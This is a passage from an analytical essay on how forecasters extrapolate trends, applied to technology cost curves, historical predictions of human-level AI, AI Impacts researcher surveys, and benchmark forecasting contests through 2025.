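Cost data fill much of this gap because researchers can reconstruct the trend at any past date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to plastics and beer, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. For each technology, they used only the data up to a given past year, projected the recent rate of improvement up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projections with the actual costs. This produced more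 than 6,000 forecasts.

Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

change in log cost this year = average rate + random shock

On a log scale, a constant percentage fall in cost is a straight line. Shocks are permanent in this model, so an unusually good year lowers the starting point for every later year. The forecaster doesn't know the average rate, so she estimates it from the last *m* years, her trend window, and projects it forward *t* years from today's cost.

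Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will occur in each of the *t* years ahead. If they are independent and each has a variance of 1, their total has a variance of *t*. Her estimate of the rate is also imperfect, because it is an average of *m* noisy yearly changes, and such an average has a variance of 1/*m*. She multiplies the estimated rate by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

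error variance = *t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term dominates in a forecast of next year, and the length of the trend window hardly matters. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the trend window, and the second is larger at longer horizons.

| Forecast horizon | Error variance, 5-year trend window | Error variance, 20-year trend window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.05 |
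| 5 years | 10 | 6.25 |
| 10 years | 30 | 15 |
| 20 years | 100 | 40 |

Using only the last five years of data doubles the error variance of a ten-year forecast, which makes the typical error about 40% larger. In a one-year forecast, the typical error rises by only 7%. A forecaster who checks her method against next year's results could therefore use a trend window that is much too short and hardly notice.

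The same arithmetic shows how the mistake affects revisions. Suppose costs fall by one point more than expected this year. A forecaster using a 5-year window lowers today's starting point by one point and raises her estimate of the yearly fall by a fifth of a point, so her forecast for ten years ahead drops by three points. With a 20-year window it would drop by 1.5 points, which is the justified revision if the true rate is constant and she has 20 years of data. For next year's forecast, the two revisions are 1.2 and 1.05 points. Extrapolation bias therefore causes slight over-revision in near forecasts and severe over-revision in distant ones.

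Squared errors in the 53 real cost series were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that part of each surprise repeats the following year and then stops, and the best fit put that part at 63%. A one-point surprise then justifies a revision of about 1.6 points at every forecast horizon. The forecaster with a 5-year window revises her forecast for next year by 1.2 points, which is too little, and her forecast for ten years ahead by three points, which is too much. She switches from under-revision to over-revision about three years out. Halperin and Mazlish found a similar switch in economic forecasts, and here her short window is the only bad habit needed to cause it. The under-revision is uncertain, however, because another way of estimating the repeated part gives 25%, which would make her revision for next year about right, and because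 yearly averaging of prices can create some of the apparent repetition by itself.

### When the rate of progress changes

The formula assumes a constant underlying rate. If the rate has changed, a long trend window will give a wrong answer however much data it contains, because the old data come from conditions that no longer exist.

If the yearly rate changed five years ago, a 5-year window captures only the new rate. A 20-year window combines five new years with fifteen old ones, so its estimate misses three-quarters of the change, and over a ten-year forecast this error adds up to 7.5 times the change. But random shocks cause less error with the long window, with a variance 15 times that of a single yearly shock, against 30 times for the short window. Overall, the short window gives the better ten-year forecast only if the rate changed by more than about half the size of a typical yearly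 shock. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of 15%, so the yearly fall would have to speed up to nearly 18% for the short window to be better.

A change of that size is hard to recognise after five years. Even if the true rate never changes, random shocks will make the last five years differ from the previous fifteen by that much about a third of the time. A forecaster who sees such a gap needs evidence beyond the numbers, such as a known reason for the change, to decide whether to switch to the short window.

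Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors generally shrank as they lengthened the window of past data used to fit the trend, up to 16 years. Beyond that, they had too few technologies for a firm result. Because older data improved the forecasts, the rates of change must have been fairly stable. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend implied, though this evidence comes from few technologies.

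Farmer and Lafond included a technology only if it had improved clearly over its whole record, which excluded cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. This selection probably makes trends look more dependable than they were. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

Experts sometimes extrapolate too little. In 2021 Jing Meng and co-authors compared experts' forecasts of energy costs with the projections of trend models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The experts had underestimated progress. The models' central forecasts also underestimated it for most of the technologies, but they were closer, and the models' ranges included the actual cost more often. These experts would have done better by giving the trend more weight. Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite research finding that forecasts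 of its cost in America were too low by about a factor of three for decades. The energy record as a whole gives no reason to assume that experts usually err in one direction. A 2022 tournament, discussed later, adds further results on clean energy.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that he now thought it might take as little as three years, but Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. When Simon's deadline passed in 1985, no machine was close to being able to do all the work a person can do.

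In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the project's leader suggested that useful machine translation might be three to five years away. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of its funding ended. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill was similarly harsh about AI research in Britain, and funding cuts followed.

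Did these forecasters extrapolate a trend, or did they misjudge how hard the remaining problems were? A simple way to separate the two is to write the forecast as a division:

years until human-level AI = remaining distance ÷ yearly progress

Extrapolation bias distorts the estimate of yearly progress, and underestimating difficulty makes the remaining work seem smaller than it is. Either error can make the predicted date too early.

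There is some evidence of extrapolation in early AI predictions. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that the abilities of thinking machines would grow rapidly until they covered the same range of problems as the human mind. They had only a few years of results to go on, starting with a program that proved theorems in logic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 RAND paper that AI projects tended to succeed quickly at first and then slow down. If he was right, forecasters who expected the early pace to continue were extrapolating too much.

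Judging by how the forecasters reasoned, the evidence seems stronger for misjudged difficulty than for extrapolation. Alan Turing's 1950 forecast is an unusually clear example. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits, noted that he could write about a thousand a day, and calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. He was estimating the work left, and didn't use a recent trend in AI.

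The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, relied on a similar guess that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh included the conference as one of five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and found that the experts were generally overconfident.

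Lighthill identified what he called the combinatorial explosion as one of the main reasons the problems were harder than they looked. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. A five-step problem has 100,000 possible paths, and a ten-step problem has ten billion. If computers double in speed every two years, searching one step further takes between six and seven years of hardware progress. A program that solves small problems quickly can therefore be very far from solving large ones, and its early successes are little indication of how far.

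Hardware also provides a rough test, because it was the one part of the field with a well-measured trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for nearly four decades. Computers became about as powerful as an optimist could have hoped, but Simon's prediction still failed. A forecaster who correctly extrapolated the hardware trend would still have been wrong about how much the hardware would achieve.

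Level error and extrapolation bias are hard to separate completely in early AI predictions. The field had no agreed measure of progress, so an impressive program could make a researcher think both that progress was fast and that little remained to be done. Without a series of measurements, no one can estimate how much weight Simon or Minsky gave to recent results. The early predictions clearly show level error but are only weak evidence of extrapolation bias.

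### The cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were wrong, so a wider sample is more informative. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They assigned a median date to each of the 95 that gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths.

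Their most quoted result, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, from a project that studies the future of AI, traced it to a misread column in the spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then divided the predictions again by who had made them:

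| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The cluster is much stronger among futurists and people trying to build AGI than among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that optimists are more likely to enter the field, which could make the median date in such groups around two decades earlier. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish a date. A 1972 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie supports this. He surveyed several dozen computer scientists in or near the field, regardless of whether they had made public predictions, and most did not expect human-level AI within forty years. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the survey as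 one prediction.

Extrapolation bias would not keep predicted dates a fixed twenty years or so away. If forecasters relied heavily on recent progress, their dates should have moved closer during the booms of the 1960s and 1980s and further away during the slumps that followed. AI Impacts found that, apart from the very earliest predictions, old and new ones had similar distributions of time remaining until the predicted date. Someone who always says "twenty years" has to move the date one year later every year, and such a string of revisions in one direction is a sign of revising too little. But most of the 95 predictions came from different people, and there are too few from any one period to show a modest reaction to news. AI Impacts considers the evidence for a fixed-distance habit weak.

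Not all of these predictions have failed. Kurzweil set 2029 as the date for a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges converse with it and can't tell it from a person. Anyone who expected human-level AI in twenty years in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is now fairly close to many forecasters' dates. If AI arrives around then, "twenty years away" will have been badly wrong in 1965 and about right in 2010, without forecasters having become any better at judging how far away it was.

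Unlike Simon, today's forecasters have a measured rate of progress, from METR's time horizon. They still have to choose which period to fit the trend to, a problem discussed later. They also have to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI, which can't be determined from past trends.

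## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Surveys of conference authors also reach researchers who would never volunteer a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024. Its report on that survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Whom AI Impacts invited |
|---|---|---|
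| 2016 | 352 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at those two and four other leading venues |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Authors at leading AI venues |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys, so comparing those two shows how researchers changed their forecasts after major news. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of both surveys.

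Two of the questions were about AI that outperforms people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that it is possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

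### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Half of them said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 (40 for HLMI) years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. Newspapers quote the year in which this average reaches 50%.

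That date may not reflect a typical respondent's view. Suppose four researchers in ten are certain that HLMI will exist by 2047 and the other six give it a one-in-six chance. The average probability is 50%, even though most of them think HLMI by then is unlikely.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) redid both steps with the 2023 answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, though, the combined result hardly changed.

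The choice of averaging method makes more difference. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities does not work, because some people answered "never" and the analysts recorded this as 100 million years. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the mean wait is more than 780,000 years and the median is 70. Taking the median probability in each year is workable, and gives a lower chance of early arrival and a higher chance of eventual arrival than taking the mean. Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate. The merged curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With the original method, the curve for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, and the one for full automation does not reach it until 2843.

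One concern in studying revisions is that a growing minority of very confident respondents could make the average date earlier even if everyone else's forecasts stayed the same. Grace and colleagues also compared individual answers after dropping the most extreme ones, using only respondents who had named years. Between 2022 and 2023, the average time until an even chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years (±5), and the equivalent for full automation fell by about 38 years (±24). The change therefore wasn't limited to a few very confident respondents, though its size for full automation is very uncertain.

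### Wording moves the dates more than a year of news

In 2023, respondents asked how likely HLMI was by certain years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, while those asked by what year its probability would reach certain levels gave it a 50% chance within 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in forecasts after ChatGPT's release, and the same kind of gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally.

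The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of occupations by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close. In all three surveys up to 2023, they were more than sixty years apart.

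Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Before answering the occupations question, respondents had been asked about a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would actually replace workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

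AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in 2022 and 2023, so wording effects can't have caused the change in forecasts between the two surveys. But these effects suggest that respondents hold no firm view about distant dates. If a researcher's answer can double depending on how the question is worded, it may also change in an exciting year, even if the researcher has concluded nothing definite about the pace of progress.

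### The revision after ChatGPT

From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The last column of the table below compares the remaining wait in 2023 with what it would have been if the 2022 date had not changed.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Wait from 2023, old date → new date | New wait as share of old |
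|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 6 → 4 years | 67% |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 37 → 24 years | 65% |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 27 → 14 years | 52% |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 141 → 93 years | 66% |

The moves of 48 and 13 years are the same share of their respective waits, although the first looks far more drastic. This can happen when the wait is calculated by dividing the remaining distance by yearly progress, as for Simon's and Minsky's predictions.

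If a forecaster decides that progress is 50% faster than she had thought, every wait shrinks to two-thirds of its length. A milestone 141 years away moves 47 years closer, one 37 years away moves about 12 years closer, and one six years away moves two years closer. Three of the four rows fit this pattern well. A single change of belief about speed can therefore produce all of the large move in the date for full automation, so the move does not by itself show that researchers overreact more at long forecast horizons. A belief that a third of the remaining work was unnecessary would have the same effect. The close match between 65% and 66% is partly luck, given the wide margin of error for full automation.

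Forecasts for the narrower tasks fit a uniform speed-up less well. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by only 1.0 years on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. If progress were 50% faster, the date for a task still five years away in 2023 would have moved earlier by 2.5 years. An average move of one year would fit tasks only two years away, and many were further off. Compared with a uniform speed-up, researchers changed their near forecasts too little or their distant ones too much, the pattern Halperin and Mazlish found for growth and inflation.

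There are more innocent explanations. Some of the tasks were already feasible or close to it, so the predicted waits for them could not fall much. Recent advances also affected some tasks more than others. ChatGPT and its rivals work with language, and with extremes excluded, the wait for writing a bestseller fell the most, by about six years. AI Impacts put the new date for that task at around 2030, which made the wait less than half as long as before. The waits for answering questions that have no settled answer and for transcribing noisy speech also fell clearly, while those for playing StarCraft and assembling LEGO hardly changed. Researchers seem to have considered what the new systems could do, at least for tasks they could picture, instead of applying the same speed-up to every task.

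Respondents moved their forecast for the full automation of AI researchers about 25 years earlier, which could also justify a larger change in the distant dates. If AI takes over AI research sooner, later developments should also arrive sooner, while a task expected in three years would hardly be affected. But this can't fully explain the larger change, because respondents didn't become more confident that AI would speed up technology explosively. In both years, the median researcher gave about even odds that the argument for such a speed-up was broadly correct.

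### Did one year of news justify it?

No one can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but it is possible to calculate how fast progress in a single year would have to be to account for a change in forecasts. Suppose researchers expected progress at its long-run pace in 2022, then raised their expectation by half after one fast year. If a third of any speed-up normally lasts, progress that year must have been two and a half times the long-run pace. If researchers simply average the last five years, the newest year has a weight of one fifth, so progress must have been three and a half times the long-run pace. With a ten-year average, it must have been six times that pace.

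The respondents' reports about their own areas show no such jump. Grace and colleagues asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the time each person had worked in an area. In 2022, 56% said the second half, and in 2023, 60% did. The question is a coarse measure, since the median respondent had worked in the area for five years and a single remarkable year would make up less than half of the second half. Still, the acceleration they saw in their own areas seems too small to explain why the expected wait for HLMI fell by a third. More of the change probably came from watching language models, which most of them had not built.

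Another question comes close to measuring extrapolation directly. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they entered it, and Grace and colleagues extended that pace in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. Researchers may have been forecasting HLMI much as if extending the trend of their own short careers. The answers for full automation, at 93 years, are far longer than such a projection, yet they fell by the same share.

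The 2023 revision may also have been overdue. Language models improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, but the forecast date for HLMI stayed where it was. Averaged over the seven years from 2016, the total shift of 14 years is two years per calendar year, which is much less dramatic. If respondents were catching up on six years of progress they had ignored, they would appear to have overreacted to the seventh.

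#### Could the respondents have changed instead?

AI Impacts surveyed different people in 2022 and 2023, so the change in sample could explain the revision in forecasts. It invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two, and their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from the other participants' date by only three months. For full automation, the difference was 6.3 years. Since the other participants made up 42% of the sample, including them could have moved the overall dates by roughly a month for HLMI and two and a half years for full automation.

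Where respondents studied mattered more. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But even if their share of the sample had risen by ten percentage points, the average forecast would have been only about a year earlier.

A change in who chose to answer is harder to rule out. Only 17% of those invited in 2022 took part, and 15% in 2023, and people impressed by ChatGPT may have been more likely to reply. But the invitations described the subject only vaguely, and just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so committed believers did not dominate the sample. On balance, a real change of opinion must account for most of the revision. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, discussed later, avoids this selection problem by asking the same people again.

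#### What the other revisions add

The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved 48 years earlier. Such a reversal may be a sign of over-revision. However, only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Because opinions on it differ by centuries, these samples are too small to take the 26-year shift seriously.

The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance also reversed direction, moving from 2025 to 2029 and then back to 2027. Part of the move to 2029 can be explained without researchers changing their minds, because each year that passes without HLMI removes some of the chance of an early arrival. This pushes the 10% date later even for someone who learns nothing else.

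If researchers made their dates too early in 2023, they should have moved them partway back in the next survey, unless further progress in AI kept them in place. The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 answers ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that dates for advanced AI as a whole became earlier again. This is evidence against a large over-revision in 2023, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since AI improved a good deal during 2024 and those gains could have offset a modest correction.

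### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts for some of the narrower tasks can already be scored. Patrick Levermore reviewed the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and found them fairly good. By the researchers' median dates, AI should have achieved nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had achieved ten. Multiplying or dividing all the predicted waits by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate. So the researchers' 2016 forecasts for tasks a few years away were neither much too early nor much too late overall.

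Researchers surveyed in 2022 made worse forecasts than those surveyed in 2016. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 that the 2022 group had expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, only around 2027. In 2023, researchers moved the date to 2025, although chatbots could arguably already do this.

Part of this poor record comes from the method. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the survey whether or not AI had achieved them, and respondents had to give either a number of years or the chance that AI would achieve the task within ten years. The fitted curves start from zero on the day of the survey, so they can't represent a belief that AI has already achieved a task. Scoring the forecasts early also over-represents tasks that AI achieved ahead of schedule.

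Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues traced back to 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the more recent surveys. Respondents in 2022 had seen six more years of AI progress than those in 2016, yet their forecasts for many tasks were further from the truth. For tasks that AI went on to achieve earlier than predicted, forecasts moved in the wrong direction up to 2022, then in the right direction in 2023, but often not far enough. In an error-on-revision test, the earlier revisions would look like over-revision and the 2023 revision like under-revision. Both patterns probably reflect the same surprise, the sudden success of language models, so they don't show whether researchers tend to revise too much or too little.

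For most of the 2023 forecasts, the date by which researchers gave even odds of success is still to come. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments, fine-tune a language model by itself, and produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist. Coding agents could do the first two before the end of 2026, so those forecasts were either somewhat too late or about right, since even odds by 2028 allow for earlier arrival.

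#### The famous open problem

The largest miss is in mathematics. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) lists the six tasks that researchers in 2023 put more than ten years away:

| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
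| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

The last task is for AI to solve a problem from a list of famous ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Researchers expected this to take longer than any of the other 38 tasks. In the December 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054, four years later than the 2050 implied by the 2023 answers.

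The later date is odd because AI's results in mathematics had improved in the meantime. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, three months after an annual review had reported that AI trailed humans in competition mathematics. The change may partly reflect a different method of analysis. AI Impacts had planned to analyse later surveys with Adamczewski's code, and switching from means to medians can move a date by several years. ChatGPT had also had little effect on researchers' forecasts on this subject. From 2022 to 2023 the time they expected to wait for AI to prove publishable theorems stayed the same, with a margin of error of about seven years, while the expected wait for HLMI fell by a third.

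In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was also proved with AI in November. The 2024 survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late. The survey defines a milestone as feasible if a laboratory could reach it within a year, so the true date could be as early as 2025.

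One early success alone might be bad luck for the forecasters. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within the first three. Adding up the equivalent chances for all six slow tasks gives 0.7 expected successes by late 2026, so the forecasts implied roughly one. But in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI proofs. A forecast that put the first such success in the 2050s was badly wrong about the state of the field in 2024.

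Over-revision can't explain this kind of error, because researchers had barely revised the forecast and, if anything, had moved it further from the outcome. A better estimate of the general pace of AI progress wouldn't have helped much either. Researchers expected AI to wire a house about ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem, and to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before, but the proofs came earlier than the dates forecast for either task. Simon and Minsky had greatly underestimated the remaining distance to human-level AI, while the researchers of 2024 overestimated the distance remaining in mathematics.

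## Benchmark forecasting contests, 2021 to 2025

Forecasters who competed to predict benchmark scores also made their largest error on mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

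MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. The other two benchmarks concern computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether AI can recognise what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

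| Benchmark | Forecast in 2021 for June 2022 | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Google published Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high.

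However, timing does not explain why the later forecasts were too low. The same forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023 and, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), 90% a year later.

These forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate, because MATH was only a few months old. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence recalled in 2023 that MATH's creators had reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would take better algorithms. Anyone who projected scores from model size alone would probably have expected even lower scores than Hypermind's forecasters did. Their mistake looks like a level error about how hard mathematics is for AI, similar to the one AI researchers later made about famous open problems.

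### The second round

Steinhardt scored the first round in July 2022, then published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). By then Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts, had opened questions on the same two language benchmarks.

| Forecast made in July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
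| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | 83% |
| Past pace continued unchanged | 85.1% | 89% |
| Actual score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The fourth row shows the forecast from assuming the recent pace would continue. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, almost entirely because of Minerva. Steinhardt looked at other benchmarks and found that slower gains usually follow a sudden jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gives a forecast score of 71%. He then weighed this against a list of possible technical improvements and moved slightly toward the Metaculus median. The score actually rose at about 55% of the earlier pace, so simple extrapolation would have overshot by 15 points.

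Extrapolating the trend worked better on MMLU. Steinhardt started from 74.2% instead of the official record of 67.5%, because two existing models were strong on different parts of the test and a combination of them would have scored about that much. From that starting point, progress at the past pace of 1.2 points a month would have led to 89%, less than three points above the actual result. The right weight on recent progress therefore differed greatly between two tests of the same kind of AI in the same year. Part of the slowdown on such tests is unavoidable because no score can exceed 100%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

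After the first round, Hypermind's crowd raised its MATH forecast for June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. This 43-point revision was almost nine-tenths of the change needed, leaving the forecast 5.5 points too low. The crowd's MMLU forecast was still almost 14 points too low. Steinhardt had said publicly that the crowd's MMLU median looked too low given what existing models could already do, but when the forecasts closed a month later, the crowd's range still fell far short of the eventual result.

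Some of this may have had little to do with anyone's beliefs. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's results thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that its display of current scores led ignorant forecasters to make lower forecasts. He also wondered whether some people had never updated their old forecasts. If many forecasts are stale, the crowd's forecast will change too little even if everyone who updates does so correctly.

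Steinhardt himself learned from his early errors. In 2021 he found Hypermind's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high, but a year later he cited his past underestimates as a reason to forecast higher. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reported that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to his median forecasts. Metaculus did slightly better, but its questions opened only after the first round, so its success doesn't show that a crowd corrected its own errors.

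Steinhardt also reviewed his reasoning. He estimated that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from a larger, better-trained model with more data, and 8 from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, with a small loss because it had seen a smaller amount of specialised mathematics. He had foreseen most of these sources but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method worth about 10 more points, but the contest's rules excluded it because of the data it used. With that method, the result would have been close to 80%, and the forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus would have been too low on both benchmarks instead of one.

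No group's revision overshot by much, even after a surprise of almost 38 points. The largest overshoot was four points, by Metaculus on MATH. Its forecast for June 2024 then rose from 83% to 88.9% between July 2022 and August 2023, and the result was about 90%, so that revision was also in the right direction and nearly large enough. However, the evidence is thin. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, produced both results in the second round, so the two benchmarks amount to little more than a single test. Errors also shrink as scores approach 100%, whether or not forecasters are improving.

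Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts made around the start of 2025 were mostly accurate for that year's benchmarks on AI research. This is some further evidence that forecasters are learning.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a larger and more varied group of forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

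The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last result is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
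| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

What these four results show about the forecasters depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If a single cause, such as unexpectedly good language models, could produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave any of them. For the domain experts, the corresponding figures are one in 500 and 8.6%. The superforecasters therefore clearly underestimated AI progress, while the experts may have been somewhat unlucky.

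In the tournament's first stage, around July, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt suggests that some of them may have run out of time to take Minerva into account. By October they had raised their forecasts a good deal, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The score still landed in the top tenth of the superforecasters' revised range, so they, like Hypermind's crowd, had raised their forecasts too little.

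### Why simple rules were hard to beat

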